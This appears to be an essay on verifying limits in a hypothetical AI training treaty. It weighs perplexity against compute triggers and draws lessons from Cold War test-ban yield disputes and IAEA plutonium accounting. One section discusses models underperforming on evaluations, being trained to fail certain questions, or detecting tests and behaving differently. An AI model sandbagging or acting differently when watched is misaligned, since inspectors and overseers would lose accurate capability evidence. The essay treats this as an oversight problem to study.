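Perplexity is also harder to compare between companies than between one company's models. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) explains that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. In the example above, a model that split the same passage into six tokens and gave it the same overall probability of 1/64 would have a perplexity of 64^(1/6) = 2 instead of 4. Scoring per character instead of per token removes this difference, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments were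 easy. The companies would still have to agree on a common test text, since each now uses its own.

### Kaplan's figures and objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan publishes the company's loss curve, welcomes shared measures and describes three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

The main limitation of perplexity is that it describes a model after pretraining, when the model has only learned to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems or writing working code, and perplexity does not measure the effect of this training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan uses for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure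 of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If a treaty capped the score at 140, no loss limit would separate o1 and o3, which exceed the cap, from the two models that comply. A limit of 0.89 would stop GPT-4.5, which complies, but allow o1 and o3. Relaxing the limit to 0.88 would change nothing, and tightening it to 0.91 would stop all four models. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

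Kaplan picked these cases to make a point. Over longer periods, lower loss has accompanied higher capability, though with large exceptions. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in perplexity, so OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models.

According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan also argues that developers could game the measure by adjusting training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays just as able, evading the limit at almost no cost. Davidmanheim considers perplexity harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that deliberately worsening it on a known text would be trivial.

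The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone will lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice settings in which a model earns rewards, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Developers could therefore respond to a perplexity limit by building smaller pretrained models and doing more reinforcement learning on them.

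Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise wants monitoring and AI's share of research to get at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objects to capability limits of any kind because developers barred from training a stronger model can keep improving their methods in the meantime. Stein-Perlman would prefer caps on compute.

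### A second test or a replacement for compute

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his view that a 10^26 threshold alone can miss strong models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, although it believes this would affect it more than most because its training is unusually efficient. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

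Perplexity would correct part of this weakness. It measures the result of pretraining, so it includes the gains from better data and model design that make it necessary to lower a compute limit every year. Mowshowitz quotes one reaction that calls it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. But replacing compute with perplexity would lose most of compute's practical advantages, because measuring perplexity requires a trained model, access to its predictions and a test text that the developer hasn't seen. A perplexity limit would also miss gains from reinforcement learning, which a compute limit partly counts.

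Perplexity is weakest at what the second test has to do, which is to provide evidence that a flagged run is harmless so that it can be cleared. Kaplan describes loss as giving "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A very low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, but a high loss doesn't show that it is harmless. Perplexity would also make some of the same errors as compute. A model that gets modest pretraining followed by very effective reinforcement learning can look harmless on both measures. Zhang and colleagues attribute enormous variability in what developers get from the same budget to the training after pretraining, and perplexity can't detect any of that variability.

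A perplexity limit would work better as an additional reason to flag runs below the trigger line. Suppose a strict limit catches half of all violators and wrongly flags 2% of compliant models, again independently of compute. If inspectors used it to clear runs above the 90% line, they would release half the violators they had caught, leaving only 44% of all violators caught. If they instead used the central compute line and also flagged any smaller run that broke the perplexity limit, expected hits would rise from 3.3 to 9.0 and expected false alarms from 1.7 to 5.4. Precision would fall only from 65% to 63%, while the share of violators caught would rise from 22% to 61%.

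The treaty needs a test of the finished model, such as the capability score on Kaplan's list, to clear flagged runs. Kaplan also proposes placing outside auditors inside companies to verify results on models that outsiders can't reach. The system with the lowest loss on Anthropic's curve is one such model, since the company uses it internally and has not released it.

### When a model performs below its real ability

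As with rebuttals under the AI Act, a violator would benefit from a low score. A developer might submit a weaker version, train the model to do badly on certain questions, or test it without the tools and reasoning time it would have in real use. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, even if nobody told it to. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of evaluation as their perplexity falls, so this problem may be worse at the capability levels a treaty would restrict.

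If half the violators above the 90% line find a way to pass the test, the share of violators caught falls from 80% to 40%, and the number of failed tests falls from 16.5 to 10.6. The drop in failed tests would look like better compliance to an inspectorate that counts failures. A pass on a test that the developer ran should therefore count for less than a pass on one that inspectors ran on the version of the model in use.

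Compute and perplexity together offer a partial check, because scaling laws predict roughly what loss a given amount of compute should produce. If a developer declares 10^26 FLOP and submits a model with the loss of a typical 10^24 FLOP run, it has either wasted most of its compute or hidden some of the model's ability. With a spread of 0.63, only about one developer in 1,300 would be that inefficient by chance, so inspectors would have good grounds to ask for an explanation. But more than a fifth of developers have less than a third of the median efficiency. A violator could make its model look three times less efficient than it was without standing out from these developers, which would be enough to make a model at twice the cap appear to be under it.

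## The 150-kiloton limit and the accusations against the Soviet Union

In the 1980s the United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to a yield, or explosive energy, of 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither government could observe the other's yields directly, so each had to infer them from distant seismic readings. The accusations arose largely because American officials had misjudged how well the rock of Kazakhstan carries tremors. Inspectors under a compute treaty would face a similar problem, since they would have to infer an AI system's capability from declared compute.

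Both governments wanted an agreement to sign at their Moscow summit that July. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, adds the military reason that missiles with several warheads had greatly reduced the need for very large tests. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, trace the 150-kiloton figure to bargaining in Washington. The head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of these limits, so van der Vink and Paine think Washington most likely chose the highest because it interfered least with American weapons development.

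The two governments began observing the treaty in 1976 but did not ratify it until 1990. They agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, since designers cannot predict a bomb's yield exactly.

### From a tremor to a yield

The first waves to reach a distant seismometer are P waves, which travel through the body of the earth much as sound travels through air. Seismologists measure their size on a logarithmic scale:

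magnitude = log10(A/T) + correction for distance,

where A is the height of the largest wave in the first few seconds and T is the time that one wave takes to pass. They average the readings of many stations and convert the result into a yield with a formula based on explosions of known yield. The United States had such data only from its own tests and a few French ones in the Sahara. It kept its official formula secret, but Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, published a version for large explosions in Nevada:

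log10(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95.

By this formula, a 150-kiloton test in Nevada has a magnitude of 5.7. A test of the same size in Kazakhstan has a higher magnitude. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains that the rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk, sits on old, cold rock that transmits them strongly. American seismologists had seen this effect in 1965, when the United States exploded an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska and the Nevada formula put its yield at 300 kilotons.

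The remedy is to subtract a fixed amount, called the bias correction, from the magnitude before applying the formula. The largest Soviet tests of the late 1970s and early 1980s had magnitudes of about 6.2, and their estimated yields depend heavily on this correction.

| Bias correction | Estimated yield of a magnitude 6.2 test in Kazakhstan |
|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2 (official US figure from 1977) | 355 kilotons |
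| 0.35 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 173 kilotons |

Seismologists could measure the bias without visiting the Soviet Union, because surface waves, which travel along the ground, largely avoid the hot rock. For 33 Soviet tests, Evernden and Marsh found that uncorrected P waves gave yields three to four times as high as surface waves did. Corrections of about 0.35 for the Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya and 0.45 for Semipalatinsk removed the discrepancy.

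The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues found that Semipalatinsk needed a correction of only 0.35. In their calculation, which the Office of Technology Assessment reproduces, the six largest tests there between 1976 and 1986 averaged 150 kilotons, with individual estimates from 140 to 161. They had chosen the correction to make the results from the two kinds of wave agree, not to make the yields match the treaty limit.

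In a compute treaty, declared compute corresponds to the tremor and the developer's efficiency to the rock. Rock that transmits well makes a lawful test look too large, whereas high efficiency makes a training run look too small. The Soviet test site therefore resembled an inefficient developer, whose runs attract suspicion even when its models are under the cap.

### What a reading above 150 means

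In the 1980s the US government described its yield estimates as accurate to a factor of 2. By the convention of the time, this meant that the true yield would fall between half and twice the estimate 95% of the time. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 2 corresponds to a standard deviation of log10(2)/1.96, or about 0.15 powers of ten. The efficiency of AI models has a spread of 0.63 on the same scale, which corresponds to a factor of 17, so compute predicts capability much less precisely than a tremor predicted yield.

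Most seismologists believed they could reduce the uncertainty factor to about 1.5 by combining P waves with two other kinds of wave. If three methods each have a factor of 2 and their errors are independent, combining them divides the logarithm of the factor by √3, which gives 2^(1/√3) ≈ 1.5. Combining methods reduces random error but does not remove a bias that all the readings share. Calibration meant setting off explosions of known yield at the Soviet site and recording their magnitudes. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that this would reduce the factor to 1.3, the figure for Nevada.

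Calibration cannot prevent some lawful tests from being estimated above the limit. If an error is as likely to raise an estimate as to lower it, about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will be estimated above 150. The Office of Technology Assessment found that, depending on the method, about 10 of the more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have central estimates above the limit. The same methods put about as many US tests above it. Twenty tests at exactly 150 kilotons would be enough to produce ten such estimates.

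An accuser therefore needs a threshold some way above the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the problem to policing a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, where a driver gets a ticket for a radar reading over 65 but not for 58.7. By that standard, an accuser would need a reading of 180 to 190 kilotons to conclude that a violation was likely. That range was too low for the accuracy the government claimed at the time, as the first row of the table shows. The calculation assumes only random errors.

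| Uncertainty factor | Share of 150-kiloton tests that read above 185 | Line that one such test in 100 would cross | Line with a 5% chance of any false accusation in 20 such tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 340 kilotons | 400 kilotons |
| 1.5 | 16% | 240 kilotons | 270 kilotons |
| 1.3 | 6% | 205 kilotons | 220 kilotons |

The last column suits a state that tests at the limit year after year, because every test is another chance of a false accusation. With a factor of 2, making false accusations this rare means missing serious violations. The estimated yield of a 300-kiloton test, twice the legal limit, would fall below the 400-kiloton line about four times in five. With a factor of 1.3, it would fall below the 220-kiloton line only about once in a hundred tests. Calibration improved verification far more than any choice of line could, for the same reason that a smaller spread in efficiency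 helped the worked treaty more than a different quantile did.

### A cautious correction and a "likely violation"

When the treaty took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed correcting for bias. According to van der Vink and Paine, the panel then recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, so that it would be unlikely to underestimate a Soviet test.

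That was the same choice as setting a trigger line at a high quantile, and it had the same drawback. If the true bias was 0.35, a lawful 150-kiloton test would be measured at about 230 kilotons on average after the official correction of 0.2. If the true bias was 0.45, it would be measured at about 310. A Soviet Union that tested right up to the limit would look to American officials like a persistent violator, and more readings would only make them more confident in that mistaken conclusion.

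Some critics thought even this correction too generous. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) complained that the government had responded to apparent violations by withholding Soviet yields from the public and then searching for a scientific reason to lower the estimates. It also made an argument that did not depend on the size of the correction. Explosions at the same site share the same bias, so seismologists can compare them reliably. The largest Soviet tests roughly doubled in yield after 1978, so if the later tests were at 150 kilotons, the earlier ones must have been at 75 or less. The Heritage Foundation found it hard to believe that the Soviet Union had spent almost three years testing at half the treaty limit, especially when it was introducing new missiles with large warheads.

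The critics were right that no correction could account for the doubling, but it could have been a rise from 75 to 150 kilotons or from 150 to 300. Their case for the second relied on a guess about Soviet behaviour. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions other explanations. Testing in Kazakhstan had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and Soviet planners may later have moved their larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya.

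Evernden and Marsh also checked the correction against evidence from outside seismology. US intelligence estimated that the warheads on several new Soviet missiles had yields of 300 to 600 kilotons. The official correction gave yields of 600 to 800 kilotons for five big tests on Novaya Zemlya before 1976, but no known Soviet warhead was that size. A correction of 0.35 gave yields of 400 to 500 kilotons for the same tests. The check assumes that Soviet engineers tested these warheads at full yield.

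In January 1984 the Reagan administration formally found that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. *NSDD 161*, a classified directive, reaffirmed the finding but acknowledged that the pattern of Soviet tests was ambiguous and verification uncertain. Reagan (1987), in *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, told Congress that testing above 150 kilotons would let the Soviet Union develop more powerful advanced weapons than the United States could under the treaty. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* put the yield of a test on 14 September 1980 at 320 to 640 kilotons, but Sykes and colleagues later calculated 150 kilotons.

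Experts inside the government disagreed too. Hafemeister, who led the State Department's technical work on nuclear testing in 1987, recalls in *Presidential Report to the Congress* (2005) that six agencies split evenly that year. The State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not think it likely that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. The arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the office of the Secretary of Defense did. The dispute was over the size of the bias correction, and President Reagan settled it by repeating the accusation. Hafemeister believes that politics influenced the process, because a Soviet violation helped the administration resist Mikhail Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban.

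### Refusing to ratify

The uncertainty about yields also became a reason not to ratify the treaty. Defense Department witnesses told the Senate in 1987 that a test they estimated at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have been as large as 300. A factor-of-2 uncertainty is much less alarming than that suggests, because a 300-kiloton test would be estimated at 150 kilotons or less only about one time in 40.

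The administration's standard of proof had also changed. In 1974 American officials had considered accuracy within a factor of 2 good enough. By 1987 the administration wanted a factor of 1.3, the accuracy it claimed for CORRTEX, a new way of measuring yields at the test site. The Office of Technology Assessment objected that the standard should depend on the danger of a violation, not on what the government's preferred instrument could do. In a compute treaty, the party that chooses the capability test could likewise require an accuracy that only its own test meets.

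As a partial remedy, the treaty required each side to hand over geological data and the yields of two past explosions for each distinct testing area, but only after ratification. The United States declined to ratify because it could not measure Soviet yields well enough, so it went without data that might have helped. The Heritage Foundation argued that the exchange would be useless or even harmful because Moscow could supply false yields. The objection was reasonable, and the Office of Technology Assessment reported that many experts doubted the value of data that nobody could check.

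Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the dispute over accuracy was mostly a way to delay a complete test ban, which the administration opposed. CORRTEX could not help monitor such a ban, because it needs preparation at a known test site and so cannot detect a secret explosion. Van der Vink and Paine were not neutral, since both favoured further limits on testing and van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study. But their account agrees with Hafemeister's, and a Pentagon official who had just left the administration wrote in 1988 that colleagues saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues.

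### The joint experiment of 1988

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. In the CORRTEX method, engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower a cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield.

CORRTEX gave readings of about 155 and 163 kilotons for the American test in Nevada, both above the limit, according to a newspaper report that van der Vink and Paine cite. The Soviet news agency said that distant seismic stations had measured 140. The US ambassador to the talks insisted that the yield was clearly below 150. That may well have been true, since both readings were within the method's stated error. But anyone who treated a central estimate above 150 as a violation would have had to accuse the United States.

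The measurements in Kazakhstan helped settle the dispute over geology. Hafemeister says they led the first Bush administration to withdraw the charge in 1990, although they should not have been necessary, because seismologists had already worked out the larger correction. In its report that February, the administration said only that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had been over the limit. In September the Senate unanimously consented to ratification, sixteen years after Nixon signed the treaty.

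New evidence also suggested that distant seismometers could measure yields accurately. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past explosions. A station in Norway had recorded suitable seismic waves from four of the more recent ones, and the yields estimated from those recordings agreed with the published figures to within a factor of 1.3, the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX. However, the sample was small, and the published yields were the Soviet Union's own figures.

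The evidence as a whole counts strongly against repeated Soviet tests at 300 kilotons, but it does not show that every test stayed below 150. Even with a correction of 0.45, the largest Semipalatinsk tests from 1978 onwards in Evernden and Marsh's sample average about 175 kilotons. They attribute the excess to small errors in the formula or differences in rock, but slight breaches could also explain it. The Soviet government itself proposed calibration in 1987, which is further evidence against large violations. Measuring the bias would sharpen estimates of past tests as well as future ones, so a government that had cheated heavily would have risked exposure.

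### Errors that a cheat can use

The Office of Technology Assessment argued that a country could not count on a factor-of-2 random error to hide tests above the limit, because nobody can predict which way the error will go. A 300-kiloton test is as likely to be measured at 600 kilotons or more as at 150 or less. The chance that two such tests would both be measured at 150 or less is about 1 in 1,600, and for three it is about 1 in 64,000. A country can exploit an error only if it is large, works in that country's favour and goes unrecognised by the other side. The bias in Kazakhstan was large, but it made Soviet tests look bigger, so it would not have helped to hide a test over the limit.

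A compute trigger removes most of this protection. Seismic error affects the reading that leads to an accusation, so bad luck can expose a cheat. When inspectors rely on declared compute, the developer chooses the number, and a run just under the trigger line is certain to go unflagged. If the developer's methods work less well than it hoped, it gets a weaker model but faces no accusation, so it can keep trying even if it has no idea how efficient its methods are.

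Most developers will have some idea of how efficient a run will be from their earlier models and small trial runs. Unlike an explosion, a large training run also takes weeks or months, so the developer can test the model along the way and learn how efficient the run is while there is still time to abandon it or continue up to the line. In the worked treaty, about 22% of runs just under the central line would produce a model more than three times over the cap. Many of the developers could tell that their run was one of these, although inspectors could not.

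Inspectors could restore some of the missing risk of detection by testing unflagged runs at random. Suppose they tested one in ten, with a test that catches 90% of violators. In the worked treaty, this would add 14 tests a year to the 60 required by the 90% line. Random testing would deter repeated violations much better than a single decisive one, because a developer that broke the cap ten times would have only a 39% chance of escaping detection every time, while one that needed only one forbidden model would have a 91% chance.

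### What a calibration shot would be for AI

A training run supervised by inspectors would be the equivalent of a calibration shot for a developer. The inspectors would confirm the compute used, C, and test the finished model to estimate its effective compute, E. The developer's efficiency would be E/C, which they could use to set a separate trigger line for that developer.

The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that the two governments could also calibrate a site by exchanging nuclear devices of known yield. This could work because the unknown in a nuclear test was the ground, which the visitors' device would shake just as the host's did. Inspectors could not calibrate a training run by bringing a standard model design and dataset to the developer's computers. The calibration run has to use the developer's own methods, because they are what the inspectors don't know.

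The developer could then cheat by using inferior methods in the calibration run to get a higher compute limit, and saving its best techniques for the real run. Calibrating a nuclear test site does not carry this risk, because it measures the properties of rock rather than the performance of a developer. Inspectors could address the Heritage Foundation's worry about false Soviet yields by measuring the calibration explosion independently, but an independent count of compute would not show whether the developer had used its best methods. Inspectors would have to compare the code and data of the calibration run with those of later runs, which raises the same secrecy problem as a rebuttal under the AI Act.

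A calibration that is right for one area may also be wrong for another, so the treaty's protocol called for two explosions in each geologically distinct area. Efficiency similarly differs between models from the same company, so calibrating every company perfectly would reduce the spread only from 0.78 to 0.63, or from a factor of 34 to a factor of 17. Calibrating Semipalatinsk was supposed to reduce the uncertainty to a factor of 1.3.

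Geology also barely changes over the life of a treaty, while training methods keep improving. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold progress a year, a developer's efficiency would grow by a factor of 1.3 in about six weeks. At the 2.1 times a year that Gundlach and colleagues estimate, it would take about four months. Because methods keep changing, a new measurement would reveal little about past runs, so it could not clear up old accusations as the Kazakh measurements did.

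The Soviet Union stood to gain from calibration because an accurate correction would lower the estimates of its yields. Inefficient AI developers would similarly be the most willing to accept it, since inspectors would raise their trigger lines, while efficient developers would prefer to refuse because their lines would be lowered. Inspectors could reasonably suspect that a developer who refused was efficient, although it might only be protecting its secrets.

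## What happens after an alarm: missing plutonium and a tremor near Novaya Zemlya

Calibration makes false alarms rarer but cannot prevent all of them, so a treaty needs a way to check an alarm before anyone makes an accusation. In the 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants to make sure nobody diverts material to weapons, spent years quietly checking a discrepancy of about 70 kg of plutonium in Japan. In the same decade, the United States protested to Moscow within days over a suspected nuclear test that was almost certainly an earthquake.

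### An error rate set in advance

Nuclear reactors produce plutonium in their fuel. A reprocessing plant dissolves the used fuel and separates out the plutonium, which can go into new fuel or bombs. About once a year, the operators measure all the plutonium in the plant and compare the total with their records. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". A shortfall may mean theft, but it can also come from measurement errors, dust stuck in the equipment or plutonium lost in the waste.

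The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which allows for losses in manufacturing. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium oxide, the powder used for fuel, into bomb components takes one to three weeks.

Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, explains how large a loss has to be before inspectors can reliably detect it. In the 1970s an IAEA advisory group set guidelines of a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion and a 5% false-alarm rate. Taking 95% and 5%, the smallest detectable loss follows in three steps:

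1. Let s be the standard deviation of the measured shortfall, in kilograms, when nothing is missing. Inspectors who raise the alarm at 1.645 × s will have a false-alarm rate of 5%.
2. If somebody removes L kilograms, the measured shortfall will average L. To catch 95% of such thefts, L must be another 1.645 × s above the alarm level.
3. The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is therefore 3.29 × s.

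In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied this formula to Rokkasho, a large Japanese reprocessing plant. With a measurement error of 1%, the international standard at the time, and one inventory a year, the smallest detectable loss was 246 kg, more than thirty significant quantities. That figure implies that just under 7,500 kg of plutonium passes through the plant each year, so s is about 75 kg and the alarm level is 123 kg. A thief who took 8 kg would have a 6% chance of setting off the alarm, barely above the 5% false alarm rate.

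Lyman, a scientist at the American advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms to catch more thefts, as airports have done since 2001. This could help at a small plant, where, if s were 4 kg, increasing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% would increase the chance of catching an 8 kg theft from 64% to 88%. But it would achieve almost nothing at Rokkasho. To catch 95% of 8 kg thefts there, inspectors would have to raise an alarm unless they measured at least 115 kg more plutonium than the records showed, and 94% of inventories with nothing stolen would set one off.

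More frequent inventories would help at Rokkasho, because less plutonium would pass through the plant between counts. Miller calculated that weekly inventories could detect the sudden removal of 8 kg. But a full inventory takes about a week, so operators would have to estimate much of the plutonium while it was still moving through the pipes. Frequent tests also produce more false alarms. If each weekly test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a plant that diverted nothing would have about a 93% chance of at least one a year.

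A compute treaty with the spread of 0.63 could not meet the IAEA's guidelines either. If inspectors in the worked example flagged only the 20 largest runs, the false-alarm rate would be about 6%, but they would catch only 57% of violators. With a spread of 0.3, about 7 runs would break the cap instead of 15, and flagging the 20 largest would catch 97% of them. The other 13 flags would be false alarms, a rate of 7%.

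The IAEA once had a relaxed detection goal for large plants, based on what their instruments could detect, but had dropped it by 1991. Lyman suspects that this hid how poor the accounting was. The IAEA also relies on cameras and seals, so a thief has to get past more than the accounting. Still, drafters of a compute treaty would also be tempted to announce a detection goal that their evidence could not meet.

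### Seventy kilograms in the glove boxes

The discrepancy of about 70 kg arose at a smaller plant in Tokai, Japan, which mixed plutonium with uranium to make reactor fuel. Workers handled the powder in 17 glove boxes, sealed chambers with gloves built into the walls. The designers had expected about 1.5 kg of plutonium to stick inside each box. Three of the boxes together held 43 kg, according to *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), a report from the anti-nuclear group WISE.

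Engineers and inspectors noticed the build-up soon after the plant opened in 1988. *Holdup Counters for the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility* (Abedin-Zadeh, Miller and colleagues, 1990) describes an instrument that estimated the plutonium in a box from the neutrons it gave off. The team came from the IAEA, the plant's operator and Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory. But the measurements had an overall uncertainty of about 15%, or 10.5 kg for 70 kg of plutonium. Even if all the plutonium was in the boxes, inspectors could not rule out that enough for a bomb was missing.

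The IAEA asked the operator to cut the boxes open, remove the plutonium and measure it directly. The operator resisted, and the two sides were still discussing it privately in May 1994, when the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaigning group in Washington, made the matter public. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy* quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman who insisted the plutonium was "not 'missing' at all". Japanese officials said they had hidden nothing from the IAEA, but admitted they had not volunteered the information to the public.

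After the disclosure, the operator agreed to shut the plant, recover the plutonium and replace the equipment, at a cost of about $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that the discrepancy was below 10 kg. Leventhal and Dolley (1999), in *The Plutonium Fallacy*, put the remainder at about 10 kg and complain that this was still more than enough for a bomb. They ran the group that had exposed the problem, so they had an interest in making it look serious, but a remainder just under 10 kg would also exceed the IAEA's 8 kg threshold. After eight years of measurement and cleaning, a large diversion was very unlikely, but a small one could not be entirely ruled out.

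The delay also damaged confidence in the inspectors. The IAEA was then pressing North Korea to account for a much smaller amount of plutonium. In a statement that appears in the IAEA's *Communication Dated 3 June 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994), North Korea used the Tokai case to accuse the agency of double standards. North Korea wrongly claimed that the IAEA had been unaware of the plutonium. Four years earlier, an IAEA employee had helped design the instrument for measuring it. The charge of favouritism was harder to answer, because the IAEA had let a friendly government's discrepancy grow for years without any public explanation. Jinzaburo Takagi, a Japanese critic of nuclear power, thought that nobody had diverted the plutonium but that other countries might reasonably suspect that someone had.

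Japan's plutonium accounts produced another alarm in 2003, at the reprocessing plant in Tokai. In January government scientists reported that the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977. According to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003), the government cut the figure to 59 kg in April and blamed a calculation error. It attributed the difference to liquid waste (106 kg), the metal casings of used fuel (12 kg) and radioactive decay (29 kg). Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely. The IAEA said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any material, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*.

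Innocent explanations are usually right, but inspectors and operators who come to expect them can overlook a real loss. In February 2005 an audit of the British nuclear site at Sellafield found 29.6 kg of plutonium unaccounted for, and the operator said this did not mean any had left its plants. Three months later the public learned that a broken pipe at the site's Thorp reprocessing plant had been leaking into the space around it. Nobody had stolen any plutonium, but the spilled liquid contained about 190 kg of it, more than twenty significant quantities. The operator had advertised almost continuous accounting at the plant, yet the accounting staff, who were the first to notice the loss, did so only eight months after the leak began.

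### A tremor in the Kara Sea

On 16 August 1997, seismometers in northern Europe recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia had its nuclear test site. Russia had signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, in 1996. The treaty was not yet in force, but its monitoring network was partly running, with a data centre in Arlington, Virginia. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997), published in the Washington Post, reconstructs how American officials responded. The table combines that account with those of the seismologist Lynn Sykes and the CIA.

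| Date in 1997 | What the technical evidence showed | What the US government did |
|---|---|---|
| 16 August | Within about an hour, computers in Arlington place the tremor at sea, over 60 miles from Novaya Zemlya | |
| 18 August | The centre's analysts confirm the location | The CIA warns senior officials of a probable nuclear test |
| 20 August | | Officials meet and order an effort to get an explanation from Moscow; formal protests follow |
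| 21 August | Norwegian seismologists tell the Pentagon that the tremor was at least 100 km from the test site | |
| 27–28 August | | Officials release a statement about "explosive characteristics"; the Washington Times publishes a leaked story |
| Early September | An Air Force study puts the tremor 130 km from the test site, at sea | The CIA-led committee reports in secret that the tremor was unconnected with the test site |
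| 17 October | | A White House official still calls an explosion more likely than not |
| 4 November | | The CIA states that the tremor was not nuclear |

Several coincidences misled the analysts. Satellite photographs showed technicians at the test site lowering equipment into holes and running cables to nearby buildings, just as they had before past tests. The tremor came close to 5 a.m. local time, and Russia had usually tested on the hour. An interagency committee chaired by the CIA discarded the readings from Russia and Sweden because it considered the instruments poorly calibrated. It concluded that the tremor was probably at sea but could have been at the test site. Whoever wrote the alert then mistakenly placed the tremor at the test site without qualification and gave the coordinates of an old Russian test.

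The activity on the island was weaker evidence than it seemed. Russia said its scientists were doing experiments in which chemical explosives blow apart nuclear material without starting a chain reaction, which the treaty allows. Sykes (1997), in *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating*, notes that the site had been unusually busy for months. Almost any tremor nearby that summer would therefore have coincided with suspicious activity. The United States did two such experiments in Nevada the same year, and while it was preparing the second, an earthquake slightly larger than the one near Novaya Zemlya struck the Nevada site.

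The best evidence about the tremor itself came from comparing its shear waves with its P waves. An earthquake is a sliding movement along a fault, so it produces stronger shear waves, relative to P waves, than an explosion does. At a station in northern Finland, the ratio of shear to P waves was clearly higher for the August tremor than for three past Russian nuclear tests. Norwegian, British and American seismologists all reached this result. Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory with no obvious reason to favour Russia, reached it too in *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* (1997) and concluded that the tremor was an earthquake.

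Similar mistakes had happened before. Sykes counts five small tremors on or near Novaya Zemlya since 1986, four of which US defence officials had called suspicious or ambiguous. Later studies identified all five as earthquakes. The planned monitoring system would have to sort about 20,000 tremors a year, so even if analysts wrongly suspected only one in a thousand, they would raise about twenty false alarms a year.

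### Eleven weeks to withdraw a charge

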